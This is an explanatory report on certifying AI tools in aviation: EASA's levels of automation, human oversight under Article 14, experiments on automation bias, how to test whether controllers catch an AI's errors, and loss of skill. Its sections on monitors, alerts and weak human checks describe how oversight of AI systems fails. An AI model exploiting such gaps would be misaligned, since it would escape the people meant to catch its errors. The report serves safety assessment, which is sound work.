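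Some systems can also take on different tasks at different times. EASA calls the full range of tasks a system could take on its "allocation scheme", and the tasks it has at a given moment its "allocation pattern". For example, a system that manages altitude might control only speed during the cruise, but speed, flaps and ailerons during the initial climb. If six tasks can each go to either the pilot or the system, there are 2⁶, or 64, possible patterns. Describing all of them and training pilots for each would be impractical, so the applicant should say which patterns the system allows, who or what can switch between them, and how the pilot knows which one is active.

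Finally, the assessor looks for leftover tasks, which fall to the person only because the machine does not do them. Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, another example in EASA's concept paper, leaves several to the crew. The system listens to taxi instructions from ground control, reads them back and plans a route. Once the crew confirms the route, the system steers the aircraft to the gate. The expected benefit is that one crew member can monitor the system instead of controlling the aircraft.

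In a preliminary table of responsibilities, the pilots do more than monitor the system. They must check that the navigation database has current airport maps, keep up with temporary notices, and decide whether conditions are suitable for auto-taxi. Pilots already judge whether they can taxi safely in fog, but judging whether a machine can is a different skill. Three parties share responsibility for the maps. Airline operations supplies them, the system loads the right one for its location, and the pilots ensure that it is current. If a map is out of date, airline staff and pilots could each assume that the other or the system has checked it.

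A long-term plan can also leave people with the tasks that automation can't do. The *A.3. Automation roadmap* from SESAR JU, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, describes a future in which people focus on situations "too complex for automation to handle". Bainbridge described the same division of work as a problem in 1983. The roadmap also includes teamwork between people and automation, which may help. Still, an assessor should ask whether anyone would deliberately design this job for a person, and whether it leaves enough ordinary work to prepare that person for the difficult cases.

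### EASA's Levels

Once the description exists, the applicant can classify the system. The class affects how much evidence EASA expects, including evidence about human factors. The table combines the boundaries in Issue 02 of the concept paper with the newer Level 0.

| Level | What the system does | Question that separates it from the level before | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | None (lowest level) | Background processing of sensor data |
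| 1A | Adds to or organises the information a person sees | Does an end user interact with it directly? | A display that makes nearby traffic easier to see |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Does it support a decision? | An assistant that suggests a diversion |
| 2A | Carries out actions under a person's direction | Does it put a decision into effect itself? | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for landing |
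| 2B | Makes some decisions and adjusts the division of tasks as it goes | Does it have some authority of its own? | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person able to step in when alerted | Has the person stopped overseeing every action? | One operator supervising several drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no end user | Is there nobody left to step in? | Fully autonomous control of a block of airspace |

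Level 0 and Level 1A can involve the same analysis. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, explains that the difference is whether an end user is in direct contact with the system.

The boundary between 2A and 2B depends on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The person has full authority at 2A and only partial authority at 2B, where they can still intervene in every action. EASA lists conflict detection and resolution as an example of 2A. This fits the AWARE tool if its assistant waits for the controller to accept each manoeuvre. If the assistant treats silence as consent, it acts without approval, which looks more like 2B, but it has none of the other features of 2B, such as adjusting the division of tasks in real time. The ten-step scale handles this case better than EASA's, so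 an assessor could usefully record a level on both.

In Issue 02, "human-AI teaming" covers both halves of Level 2. In Level 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, the system helps a person reach their own goal and follows a division of tasks fixed in advance. In Level 2B, which it calls collaboration, the person and system share a goal. A 2B system should be able to propose an alternative, give reasons for it and respond if the person rejects it. A pilot might have it handle the radio for the rest of the flight, or run a single check during a busy moment. This adds to the pilot's work, because the pilot has to assess the system's arguments and remember who is currently doing what.

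*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places the critical threshold between EASA's Levels 2A and 2B. AI up to 2A is arguably just more automation, but from 2B the pilot works with a system that can start tasks and negotiate over priorities. The paper reported in January 2025 that no civil aviation system did this, and EASA had to invent an example, Proxima, because it had no convincing real one for Level 2. The guidance for 2B therefore rests on little operational experience.

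The pilots' demand for full human control conflicts with EASA's Level 2B as well as Level 3. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that it would caution against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority, and EASA's definition of Level 2B gives the system some of that authority.

The applicant should classify the whole system by the highest level it reaches, keep that level even if the system has less demanding modes, and assume the higher level when in doubt. The AWARE tool's advisory mode would be close to 1B on its own, but the whole tool belongs in Level 2 because it can also execute manoeuvres. EASA warns against splitting a system into very small functions, because some of them may run automatically with no one meant to supervise them, which would give the system too high a class.

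The auto-taxi example does not follow these rules. The crew can override everything the system does except its readback of instructions to ground control, which it sends without waiting for approval. The example describes this as only partial authority for the crew, as at 2B, but still classifies the system as 2A. The stated reason is that a system should get the level it most closely resembles, even if it has one or a few features of a higher level.

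The stricter rule is safer here. Ground controllers use readbacks to confirm that the crew has understood an instruction. When the system reads back the instruction instead, the controller learns only what the system understood. The crew confirms the first route, which reduces the risk, but ground control can change the instructions while the aircraft is moving, and the system then adjusts the route itself. If EASA kept the 2A class, it could still hold the readback function to the 2B objectives.

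### Level 3, where the person is remote or absent

Issue 02 defines Level 3 but gives no detailed guidance on it. Issue 03, which is still a draft, does provide that guidance. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of oversight in the draft. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring instead of a person.

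Under remote oversight, the machine takes over noticing problems, but a person still has to understand them and decide what to do, often without having followed the events that led up to them. The person's ability to override the system is of little use if nobody is responsible for noticing a missing alert. Someone who supervises several drones may also get two alerts at once. The description therefore needs rows for late, missing and simultaneous alerts.

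With delegated oversight, the "after" column for the operation itself may contain no people. People outside it still decide whether the day's conditions are suitable, maintain the oversight system, and respond if both that system and the one it oversees fail. People in neighbouring operations also have roles. If software runs a block of airspace with no controller, controllers of adjacent airspace still exchange traffic with it and may be the first to notice a problem.

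According to the essay, both arrangements are meant to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. This is plausible for a remote operator but harder to accept for delegated oversight, because Article 14 requires that natural persons be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Aviation rules only have to take that article into account, so EASA has some flexibility, but it would still need to explain how one machine monitoring another counts as human oversight.

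### The Digital Executive and the human planner

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025), the report on EASA's survey of aviation professionals, describes a detailed case set in 2035 in a control centre responsible for much of the upper airspace over Germany. Two controllers used to handle each sector. Now a "Digital Executive" detects conflicts, carries out solutions automatically, and communicates with aircraft and other controllers by synthetic speech, speech recognition and messages. A human planner coordinates traffic into and out of the sector and can communicate with the software much as they would with a human colleague.

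The scenario does not describe how the two controllers divided their work, so the "before" column below follows the usual split between a tactical and a planning controller.

| Task | Before: two controllers | After: Digital Executive and human planner | What the scenario leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate traffic into and out of the sector | Planning controller | Human planner | How the planner knows how much traffic the software can handle |
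| Sense: follow aircraft and radio calls | Tactical controller, with the planner also following | Digital Executive | Whether the planner still follows them |
| Analyse: detect conflicts | Tactical controller, with the planner looking further ahead | Digital Executive | Who looks for conflicts the software misses |
| Decide: choose a manoeuvre | Tactical controller | Digital Executive | Whether the planner sees it first and can veto it |
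| Act: instruct the pilot and check the readback | Tactical controller | Digital Executive | Who notices if the software mishears a reply |
| Handle an emergency | Tactical controller, with the planner's help | Not stated | Who decides, and who talks to the pilot |
| Notice that the partner is struggling | Each controller, for the other | Not stated | What signs of trouble the software gives |
| Take over when the partner fails | The other controller or a colleague | Not stated | Whether the planner has the skill, information and time |

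The table shows that automating the tactical job also changes the planner's work, which a short summary of the project might miss because the planner's official task hardly changes. A planner who used to judge how busy a colleague was now has to judge the limits of a machine, which may show no sign of strain before it makes a mistake. If the automation failed, a planner working alone would have to do both jobs until someone else arrived.

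The means of communication also matters. When a human colleague talks to pilots, the planner can overhear that a crew is confused or in a hurry. Synthetic speech could preserve some of this if the planner can hear it. Messages between machines would not, and SESAR JU expects in its roadmap that voice will stop being the primary means of communication. The planner may then need a display to replace what they used to overhear, even though nobody would have listed overhearing as a task.

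Berlenga describes the arrangement as collaboration, the term EASA uses for 2B. But a 2B system must let the end user intervene in every decision or action, and the scenario does not specify that the planner can stop the Digital Executive's instructions. If the planner can intervene only after an alert, the system is at 3A. If the planner cannot intervene at all, control of the traffic is effectively at 3B, even with a person sitting next to the machine. The level depends on what the planner can see and override, and the applicant has to specify both.

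Later in the scenario, the Digital Executive fails and aircraft lose their required separation, though without further consequences. An assessor would want to know whether the planner could have anticipated this. The planner had some chance of catching the error if the software chose a bad manoeuvre and displayed it for 30 seconds, but practically none if it misheard a pilot on a channel the planner wasn't following. The scenario describes the planner's job in the same words for both cases, although the jobs are different.

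Among the professionals who answered, about 61% were at least a bit comfortable with such a partner, and 58% leaned towards accepting it. Slightly over 200 of the survey's 231 respondents answered these questions. Many of the 40 who leaned against accepting the partner wanted assurance of human oversight, and one asked for a system that would keep them "in the loop" and let them override its decisions. The respondents had to imagine what the planner would do in an emergency or a failure, so their answers are weak evidence about this particular job.

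### When a system is classed too low

A tool's class can be correct on paper and still not match how people use the tool. For example, software that proposes a landing order for aircraft is close to one of EASA's examples of 1B. The controller makes the decision because they can accept or change each proposal. But if controllers in practice accept every proposal within a second or two, the software is making the decision, and the controller's click is only the last step in carrying it out. In terms of who decides, the tool has moved into Level 2, although its code is unchanged.

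A system's class affects its protections. At 2A, EASA expects the system to give feedback in time for the person to double-check or veto its action. At 1B, the person has supposedly already made the decision, so an applicant can argue that a separate chance to veto is unnecessary. As a result, the users who most need help with checking could have a tool that was not designed to provide it.

EASA's method doesn't detect this, because it classifies systems by their capabilities and level of authority. This approach makes sense because developers need to know a system's class during design, long before anyone can observe how people use it. Raising the class whenever users became less careful would also penalize manufacturers for an airline's or service provider's poor supervision.

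EASA's Asia-Pacific paper raises the question of whether the human role is realistic. An assessor can catch some unrealistic roles early with simple arithmetic. Suppose the software will make 60 proposals an hour and a proper check takes 20 seconds. Checking them all would take 20 minutes of every hour. If the controller's other tasks already fill 50 minutes, the concept of operations describes 70 minutes of work per hour, and the controller will probably stop checking.

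Once the system is in use, the share of proposals that people accept can be a misleading measure of how well they check them. If 4 of 200 proposals are wrong, a controller who checks perfectly will accept the other 196, or 98%, while one who checks nothing will accept 100%. Normal variation could easily hide this difference. A high acceptance rate may just mean that the tool is good, so the more important measure is how people handled the 4 wrong proposals.

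The best solution is probably to keep the 1B class but treat the person's check as an assumption that the applicant must state and the deployer must verify. If the time calculation fails, or operational evidence shows that the person has stopped checking, the authority should also apply the relevant 2A objectives. EASA's rule to assume the higher level when in doubt supports this approach, although EASA wrote it for doubts about the system, not its users.

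### The nuclear regulator's sequence

EASA's concept paper contains good questions about human roles but spreads them across many objectives. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more connected method in its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012). Commission staff use this guidance to review how an applicant has planned for the people who will run a plant. The binding requirements are in the regulations.

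The model has twelve elements. The applicant first plans the human factors work and reviews problems at similar plants. It then identifies the functions needed to keep the plant safe, assigns each one to people, automation or both, and explains why. The allocation has to include the human duties that automation creates, such as monitoring an automatic function, detecting its failure and taking over. The applicant must also review all the duties assigned to people together, because duties that are reasonable individually can still add up to too much.

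The next step is task analysis, in which the applicant works out what information people need for each task, what they must decide and do, and how long they have. The results help the applicant decide how many staff it needs and with what qualifications, though nuclear rules already set minimum staffing for the control room. The applicant also identifies the human actions that matter most to safety and gives them special attention. It completes the displays and controls, procedures and training only after these steps. Crews then test the result in realistic simulated scenarios, and the applicant checks that the finished plant matches the tested design. Once the plant is running, the operator monitors whether later changes worsen human performance.

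The applicant may have to return to earlier steps. If task analysis shows that an operator has to do two things at once, the applicant must change the staffing, the design or the original allocation. For the Digital Executive, the provider would start from "take over when the software fails" and work out what the planner needs to see, how quickly they must act, and whether one person can do it. If not, the provider has to bring in a second controller or redesign the software before writing a training course.

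A nuclear applicant can plan the control room, crew and training together. This would be harder in aviation, where a manufacturer may design the system, an airline or service provider decides who works with it, and a training school teaches those people, each under a different approval. The manufacturer's assumptions about the people using the system can be lost between these organisations. A written table of tasks, passed from one organisation to the next and updated whenever the software or procedures change, would preserve many of those assumptions.

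The 2012 model also predates today's AI. It depends on the applicant being able to say fairly precisely what each automatic function will do, which is difficult for a system that has learned its behaviour from data. The simulated scenarios therefore need to include errors that look plausible to the crew, as well as failures that trigger an alarm.

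## Testing whether people can still catch the system's errors

Before anyone runs a simulation with a plausible error in it, the applicant and the authority need to agree on what counts as catching the error, how quickly a person must catch it, and how many misses are too many. EASA's guidance offers a starting point for defining what counts as catching an error, but gives no figures for the time limit or the acceptable number of misses.

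### Where reliance becomes over-reliance

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper treats reliance as over-reliance when the end user can no longer perform oversight. Suppose the conflict tool proposes a turn towards a third aircraft that it has not accounted for. A controller who relies on the tool will refuse the turn, while one who over-relies on it will allow it. The two behave alike on an ordinary day, so an assessor can tell them apart only when the tool is wrong.

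In Objective ET-02, EASA asks the applicant to ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating overreliance", and it applies the same standard to emotional attachment, addictive behaviour and manipulation. The suggested way to comply is stricter because it rules out any system with the potential to create overreliance. As evidence, EASA wants the applicant to use requirements-based tests, which check a product against its written requirements, to verify that end users can perform oversight.

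Read literally, this objective requires the applicant to eliminate the risk of over-reliance, which is impossible for any useful system. A controller whose tool is right 999 times in 1,000 has a good reason to stop checking it, and the reason gets stronger as the tool improves. EASA takes a more workable position in an annex to the same paper, where it describes over-reliance as a safety risk that may occur in operations and expects organisations to monitor it in service and prevent it through training. This implies that some risk will remain after the applicant has done its part.

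"No risk" makes more sense for attachment or manipulation than for over-reliance, because a developer can leave out a flattering personality, but over-reliance also depends on workload, habit and how long the system has gone without a visible mistake. EASA may be separating over-reliance from attachment. Waller's slides label ET-02 "Human attachment" and include a note that over-reliance is moving to the human factors part of the framework. Until the final specifications appear, a sensible assessor would treat "no risk" as the aim and base the decision on the test.

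The test also has to show whether controllers oversee the tool during routine work, such as on a quiet day after six months of good advice. Controllers who know that an examiner has planted errors will look for them and may find them all, but that would prove only that they are able to oversee the tool.

### What Article 14 and CS 25.1302 require

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the AI Act's article on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Developers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

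A requirement for awareness is easy to meet, and a developer might argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, finds the requirement hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. In a control centre, the air navigation service provider controls much of that context, such as how many aircraft each controller handles and how long shifts last. For aviation, the Commission could write a stronger rule that requires evidence that people can detect the system's errors.

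Article 14 also calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. An aircraft in flight may have no such state, so EASA prefers to ask whether the end user can safely override the operation.

Deployers can also rely too much on the human overseer. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that they may wrongly assume an operator will detect and deal with every anomaly. Safety assessors make the same mistake if they list "controller monitors" as the protection against every software error and assign no probability to the controller missing one.

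A more demanding rule for the cockpits of large aeroplanes has existed since 2007. CS 25.1302, which appears with its guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, requires the applicant to show that a trained crew can safely do the tasks associated with the equipment, whether it is used alone or with other equipment. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the design must also let the crew manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make with it. The rule doesn't name automation bias, but it covers it, since accepting a wrong recommendation is surely one of those errors.

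The guidance warns that authorities used to accept designs known to contribute to errors because they assumed training or procedures would compensate, and that this is often inappropriate. An applicant who answers every concern about over-reliance by promising training is making the same argument.

The US federal code, published online as the eCFR, contains a rule that closely matches EASA's CS 25.1302. Industry also has methods for working with the rule. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), covers errors of commission (wrong actions) and errors of omission (missing actions). EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2022) proposed changes to CS 25.1302 and its guidance, so an assessor should check which amendment applies to the project. The rule doesn't cover a controller's workstation or an engineer's tablet, and its requirement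 for "predictable" behavior may be hard to meet with a learned system.

### Experiments on missed failures and wrong advice

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic experiment in 1993, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. In a simple flight simulation, volunteers tracked a target, managed fuel and watched engine gauges for malfunctions, all at the same time. Automation handled the gauges but missed some malfunctions, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. The automation's reliability stayed constant over four 30-minute sessions for some volunteers, while for others it switched every ten minutes between detecting about 56% and about 88% of malfunctions.

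Volunteers using automation of constant reliability detected about a third of its failures, compared with about 82% for those using automation whose reliability varied. The gap opened after roughly 20 minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the gauges detected failures accurately. People seem to shift their attention to other work once the automation has proved steady, as companies hope they will when they automate a task.

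Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because someone watching several displays has to divide their attention and will miss things even with an ideal strategy. This is a fair objection to blaming the operator. It matters less to the regulator, because the aircraft are in the same danger whether the controller was careless or reasonably watching something else. But the cause affects the remedy, so a test should record which information people looked at as well as what they caught.

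Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both missed warnings and wrong advice in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simple simulator with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were always right.

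Professional pilots also overlook automation failures. In *Automation Bias* (1998), a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed about 55% of the failures that affected the flight. They also received a false engine-fire message that other indications contradicted. Every pilot who dealt with it shut down the engine, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. A pilot may therefore sincerely report a check that did not happen, which matters for investigators as well as assessors.

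The experiment closest to the conflict tool is Metzger and Parasuraman's *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005). Experienced controllers worked simulated traffic with a conflict-detection aid. When the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and lowered their workload. When it missed a conflict, the controllers were worse at finding that conflict than when they worked without the aid. The same tool can therefore improve safety most of the time but make its rare failures more dangerous, so an assessor needs to measure performance in both conditions.

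Those studies used conventional automation. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with a modern language model in 2025, though with doctors. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. One group received correct diagnostic recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The group given errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The trial compared good advice with bad, so it did not measure how the physicians would have done alone. The result suggests that trained professionals who know about AI errors still accept some of them.

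Recent evidence from aviation is weaker, because neither Berlenga's survey nor Hendrikse's measured whether anyone caught a wrong recommendation. An applicant with a new AI tool therefore can't simply take a detection rate from the literature, and would have trouble justifying one from a 1993 study of students watching gauges.

### Asiana 214 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three passengers died. The weather was clear, and the crew were flying a visual approach while the airport's electronic glide path was out of service.

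According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that combination of modes, the automatic throttle no longer controlled speed, but he believed it still would. The target speed was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103 knots before impact, and none of the pilots in the cockpit reacted in time.

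No equipment had failed in the Asiana accident. The NTSB attributed the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also criticised the system's complexity and the way Boeing and Asiana had explained it. EASA had earlier called similar throttle behaviour on the Boeing 787 inconsistent from a human factors point of view. The accident is a good example of over-reliance in EASA's sense, because the crew had an airspeed display in front of them but were no longer monitoring their speed. It also shows why tests need to include cases in which the automation works as designed but the person misunderstands what it is doing.

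The Boeing 737 MAX accidents exposed an assumption about how fast pilots would respond. Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people. On both flights, a single faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail.

In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and counter unwanted stabiliser movement. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a reaction time of four seconds, but that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser movement without the sensor failure that caused it in the accidents. That failure also set off a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude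 indications, so the crews had to identify the real problem amid several alarms.

The pilots of Ethiopian 302 cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the published procedure instructed, but could not then move the stabiliser by hand. After they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Noticing an error is only useful if the person can still recover from it, so a test should time people until the aircraft is safe.

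MCAS followed fixed rules, and Boeing's engineers knew what it would do. With a learned system, the applicant may not know what the errors will look like, which makes it harder to defend an untested assumption about how quickly people will react to them.

### How the catch rate changes the risk

The rate of uncaught errors is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people miss. Suppose a tool errs once in 1,000 decisions and controllers catch 90% of its errors. Over a million decisions, it makes 1,000 errors and 100 get through. If the catch rate falls to 50%, 500 get through, which is five times as many even though the software hasn't changed.

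The same arithmetic applies to upgrades. If the developer cuts the error rate to one in 5,000, the tool makes 200 errors in a million decisions. But if controllers come to trust the better tool so much that they catch only half of those errors, 100 still get through, the same number as before the upgrade. An application that included only the improved accuracy would therefore show a large safety gain when there was none.

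Other protections, such as collision-avoidance equipment on board the aircraft, can keep an uncaught error from causing an accident. People working without the tool also make mistakes, so the tool can still be an improvement even if people catch its errors at a mediocre rate. The applicant has to compare measured error rates with and without the tool.

### Setting up the test

A test of the AWARE conflict tool could start from the failures listed in its description. In some scenarios, the tool would miss a conflict. In others, it would propose a manoeuvre that looks reasonable but creates a new conflict, or calculate correctly from an outdated flight path. The authority should choose some of the faults itself, since developers will naturally think of the errors they have already guarded against.

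The participants should be ordinary controllers, including some with little experience, who have used the tool long enough to form habits. A week of trouble-free use before the test would be better than a morning's introduction. They have to consent to a study in which the tool may make mistakes, but they should not know when or how. The provider should also promise that the results will not affect anyone's licence, or people will behave as they do in an exam.

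The faults also have to be rare, which is the hardest condition to meet. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A simulator session with a fault every five minutes will overstate how well controllers catch faults. But at 60 proposals an hour, a tool that errs once in 1,000 proposals makes one error about every 17 hours, and nobody can run hundreds of simulations that long. One hidden fault late in a session of two or three hours is a reasonable compromise, as long as the applicant admits that the real catch rate may be lower.

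Each controller should also work comparable traffic without the tool. Some conflicts are hard for anyone to spot, so without this baseline an assessor could blame the tool for misses that would have happened anyway, or overlook misses it caused.

A response counts as a catch only if the controller rejects or corrects the faulty output early enough to keep the aircraft separated. The applicant should measure the time from when the error first becomes visible to when the aircraft are on safe paths, and should report the slowest responses along with the average. If execution mode gives a controller 30 seconds and one controller in ten needs 40, a tenth of controllers will respond too late even if the average is 15 seconds.

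The test also needs to include correct proposals that look odd. Otherwise, someone who rejects every proposal gets a perfect score. A controller who rejects sound advice in heavy traffic creates extra work and perhaps danger.

The pass mark should come from the safety assessment and be set before anyone sees the results, because a mark chosen afterwards tends to match whatever people achieved. Suppose the assessment allows one uncaught error in 50,000 decisions and the tool errs once in 1,000. People may then miss at most one error in 50, so the required catch rate is 98%. Under the guidance to CS 25.1302, an applicant and EASA can agree during planning that a human factors evaluation will count as evidence, which EASA calls "certification credit". That is a good time to set the pass mark.

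### How many trials are enough

Suppose 30 controllers each face one hidden fault and all 30 catch it. The applicant might report a catch rate of 100%, but the test shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below about 10%. If the miss rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no misses in 30 independent trials would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At a miss rate of 9%, it would be about 6%.

After a run of trials with no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of trials. To show that it is below 1%, the applicant needs about 300 trials without a miss. If there is even one miss, the applicant needs many more trials.

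| Miss rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The trials also have to be independent. If 60 controllers face five faults each, the 300 trials are not independent, because a controller who has found one fault will be looking for the next, and some people are consistently better at finding faults than others. If the results for the same person have a correlation of 0.2, a standard correction reduces the 300 trials to the equivalent of about 167. Even if the controllers catch every fault, the test then rules out only miss rates above roughly 1.8%.

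Each type of fault also needs its own 300 trials. Controllers might catch nearly every bad manoeuvre that the tool displays but almost never notice a conflict that it does not display, and a combined score would hide this difference. Running 300 two-hour sessions would take 600 controller-hours for each type of fault, and control centres are often short of staff.

Few applicants will do that for a modest advisory tool, and regulators probably shouldn't insist on it. It would be better to limit how much safety the applicant may attribute to the human check. If 30 clean trials support a catch rate of about 90%, the assessment should assume no more than 90%. To stay within one uncaught error in 50,000 decisions, the tool must then err no more than once in 5,000, or some other protection has to make up the difference. The assessment then depends more on the software, which developers can test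 millions of times on recorded traffic.

The same arithmetic settles the argument about "no risk" in ET-02. No finite number of trials can show that a miss rate is zero.

### Explanations, alerts and workload

When a test goes badly, applicants often propose having the system explain its recommendations. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer easier than working it out alone.

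For the conflict tool, a paragraph on why a left turn is best would probably do little to help the controller catch errors. A display that draws the future paths of both aircraft and every other aircraft nearby might let the controller see a mistake in two seconds. The applicant should also test the explanation with wrong proposals, since an explanation that sounds convincing could lead controllers to miss more errors.

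The timing of advice may matter as much as its content. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 32 professional pilots deciding where to divert, and compared a system that recommended airports with one that supported the pilots continuously as they gathered information. Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they had both kinds of help. A system could also make people record their own choice before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. These measures would suit a diversion with 20 minutes to spare better than a conflict proposal that expires after 30 seconds.

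Alerts help when the system or a separate monitor can detect a problem. On Asiana 214, however, a low-speed alert sounded only about ten seconds before impact, too late to climb away. On the 737 MAX, the crews had too many warnings at once. When errors are rare, even a monitor that is very accurate by engineering standards can make human checking worse, because most of its alerts may be false. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the conflict tool's errors and wrongly flags 1% of its correct proposals. In 100,000 decisions, with 100 errors, it would raise 95 true alerts and 999 false ones. More than nine in ten alerts would be false, and controllers would soon learn to dismiss them.

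Warning people about automation bias has a limited effect. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, training about the bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events that the automation did not report. Teams of two did no better than individuals. A second person is most useful when they check without first seeing what the machine proposed or what their colleague accepted.

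Changing the workload has better experimental support. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reported in 1996 that people who got a task back for ten minutes of manual control became better at detecting failures when the automation resumed. This supports Bainbridge's suggestion of some hands-on control in every shift, which controllers could do safely when traffic is light. Taking away other tasks is riskier. The volunteers who only watched gauges in 1993 did well over short sessions with frequent failures, but a controller with nothing else to do would soon reach the half-hour limit that Bainbridge described. A controller needs enough work to stay engaged and enough spare time to check the system, and the right balance will differ between a busy afternoon and a night shift.

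Each of these measures changes the job again, so the applicant must repeat the relevant trials with the measure in place. If the catch rate still falls short, the authority can restrict the tool to advisory mode, limit how much traffic a controller may handle with it, or refuse approval.

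## Assessing how much skill people will lose

A test before approval measures people who learned the job without the tool. A controller who resolved conflicts by hand until last month can probably still do so if the software stops. After two years of watching the software do it, the same controller may be much slower, so good results before approval are weak evidence of how well controllers will perform in the third year. The authority also needs to forecast which skills will fade, how quickly, and which losses would matter.

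### What EASA asks for in ET-08

In Objective ET-08, EASA asks the applicant to assess the risk of deskilling, then reduce it through a training needs analysis and the resulting training. The applicant should identify the skills people need and give them a way to keep those skills, such as practice in a controlled environment, then evaluate at the end of the training programme whether people are still proficient enough. EASA doesn't explain how to estimate how much skill people will lose, and it sets no figure for adequate proficiency.

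The neighbouring objective, ET-07, covers the new skills that people need to work with the system. EASA expects people to learn these through theoretical and practical training, followed by mentoring on the job. The two objectives may leave out a controller who joins after the tool arrives, because resolving conflicts unaided is not a new skill that the tool requires, and the recruit never had that skill to lose. Bainbridge worried in 1983 about operators who start after automation. The safest reading is that the applicant must teach recruits every skill that experienced staff are supposed to retain.

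EASA expects a stricter analysis at Level 2B than at 2A. This is partly justified, because a system with some authority of its own can take over more of the job. But skills fade from lack of use, and the Levels measure a system's authority, not how much practice people get. If a 2A system always performs the same task, people get no practice at it, whereas a 2B system that passes a task back and forth may leave them some. Even a Level 1 tool that only points things out can lead people to search less for themselves. An assessor should therefore use the Level to set the minimum depth of the analysis, and go deeper wherever the tool removes most of the practice.

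ET-08 may change. Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists the ethics requirements that EASA was planning, as of November 2025, for its new rules, and deskilling is not among them. EASA may have moved it to the human factors guidance along with over-reliance.

### Listing the skills and counting the practice

The assessor can begin with the before-and-after table of tasks and mark every task that a person would take back if the system failed. For the AWARE conflict tool, these tasks include spotting conflicts without a warning, choosing a manoeuvre and dealing with several conflicts at once. The list should be based on what people would have to do after a failure rather than on the existing training syllabus, which may never have covered what they will need.

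On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the two copilots at the controls pulled the nose up too far. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) published its *Final Report* in 2012. According to AVweb's summary, *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Neither had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

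The investigators thought this lack of training "likely contributed" to the copilot's inappropriate control inputs, FlightGlobal reported. They also blamed the shock of the autopilot disconnecting. Nobody had taught the copilot the skill he lacked, so the accident was not a case of deskilling, although people often cite it as one. The autopilot normally flew at that altitude, which probably made the gap in training easy to overlook. An applicant would have found the gap by asking what a crew must do at high altitude with no autopilot and no reliable airspeed, but not by asking only which existing skills would fade.

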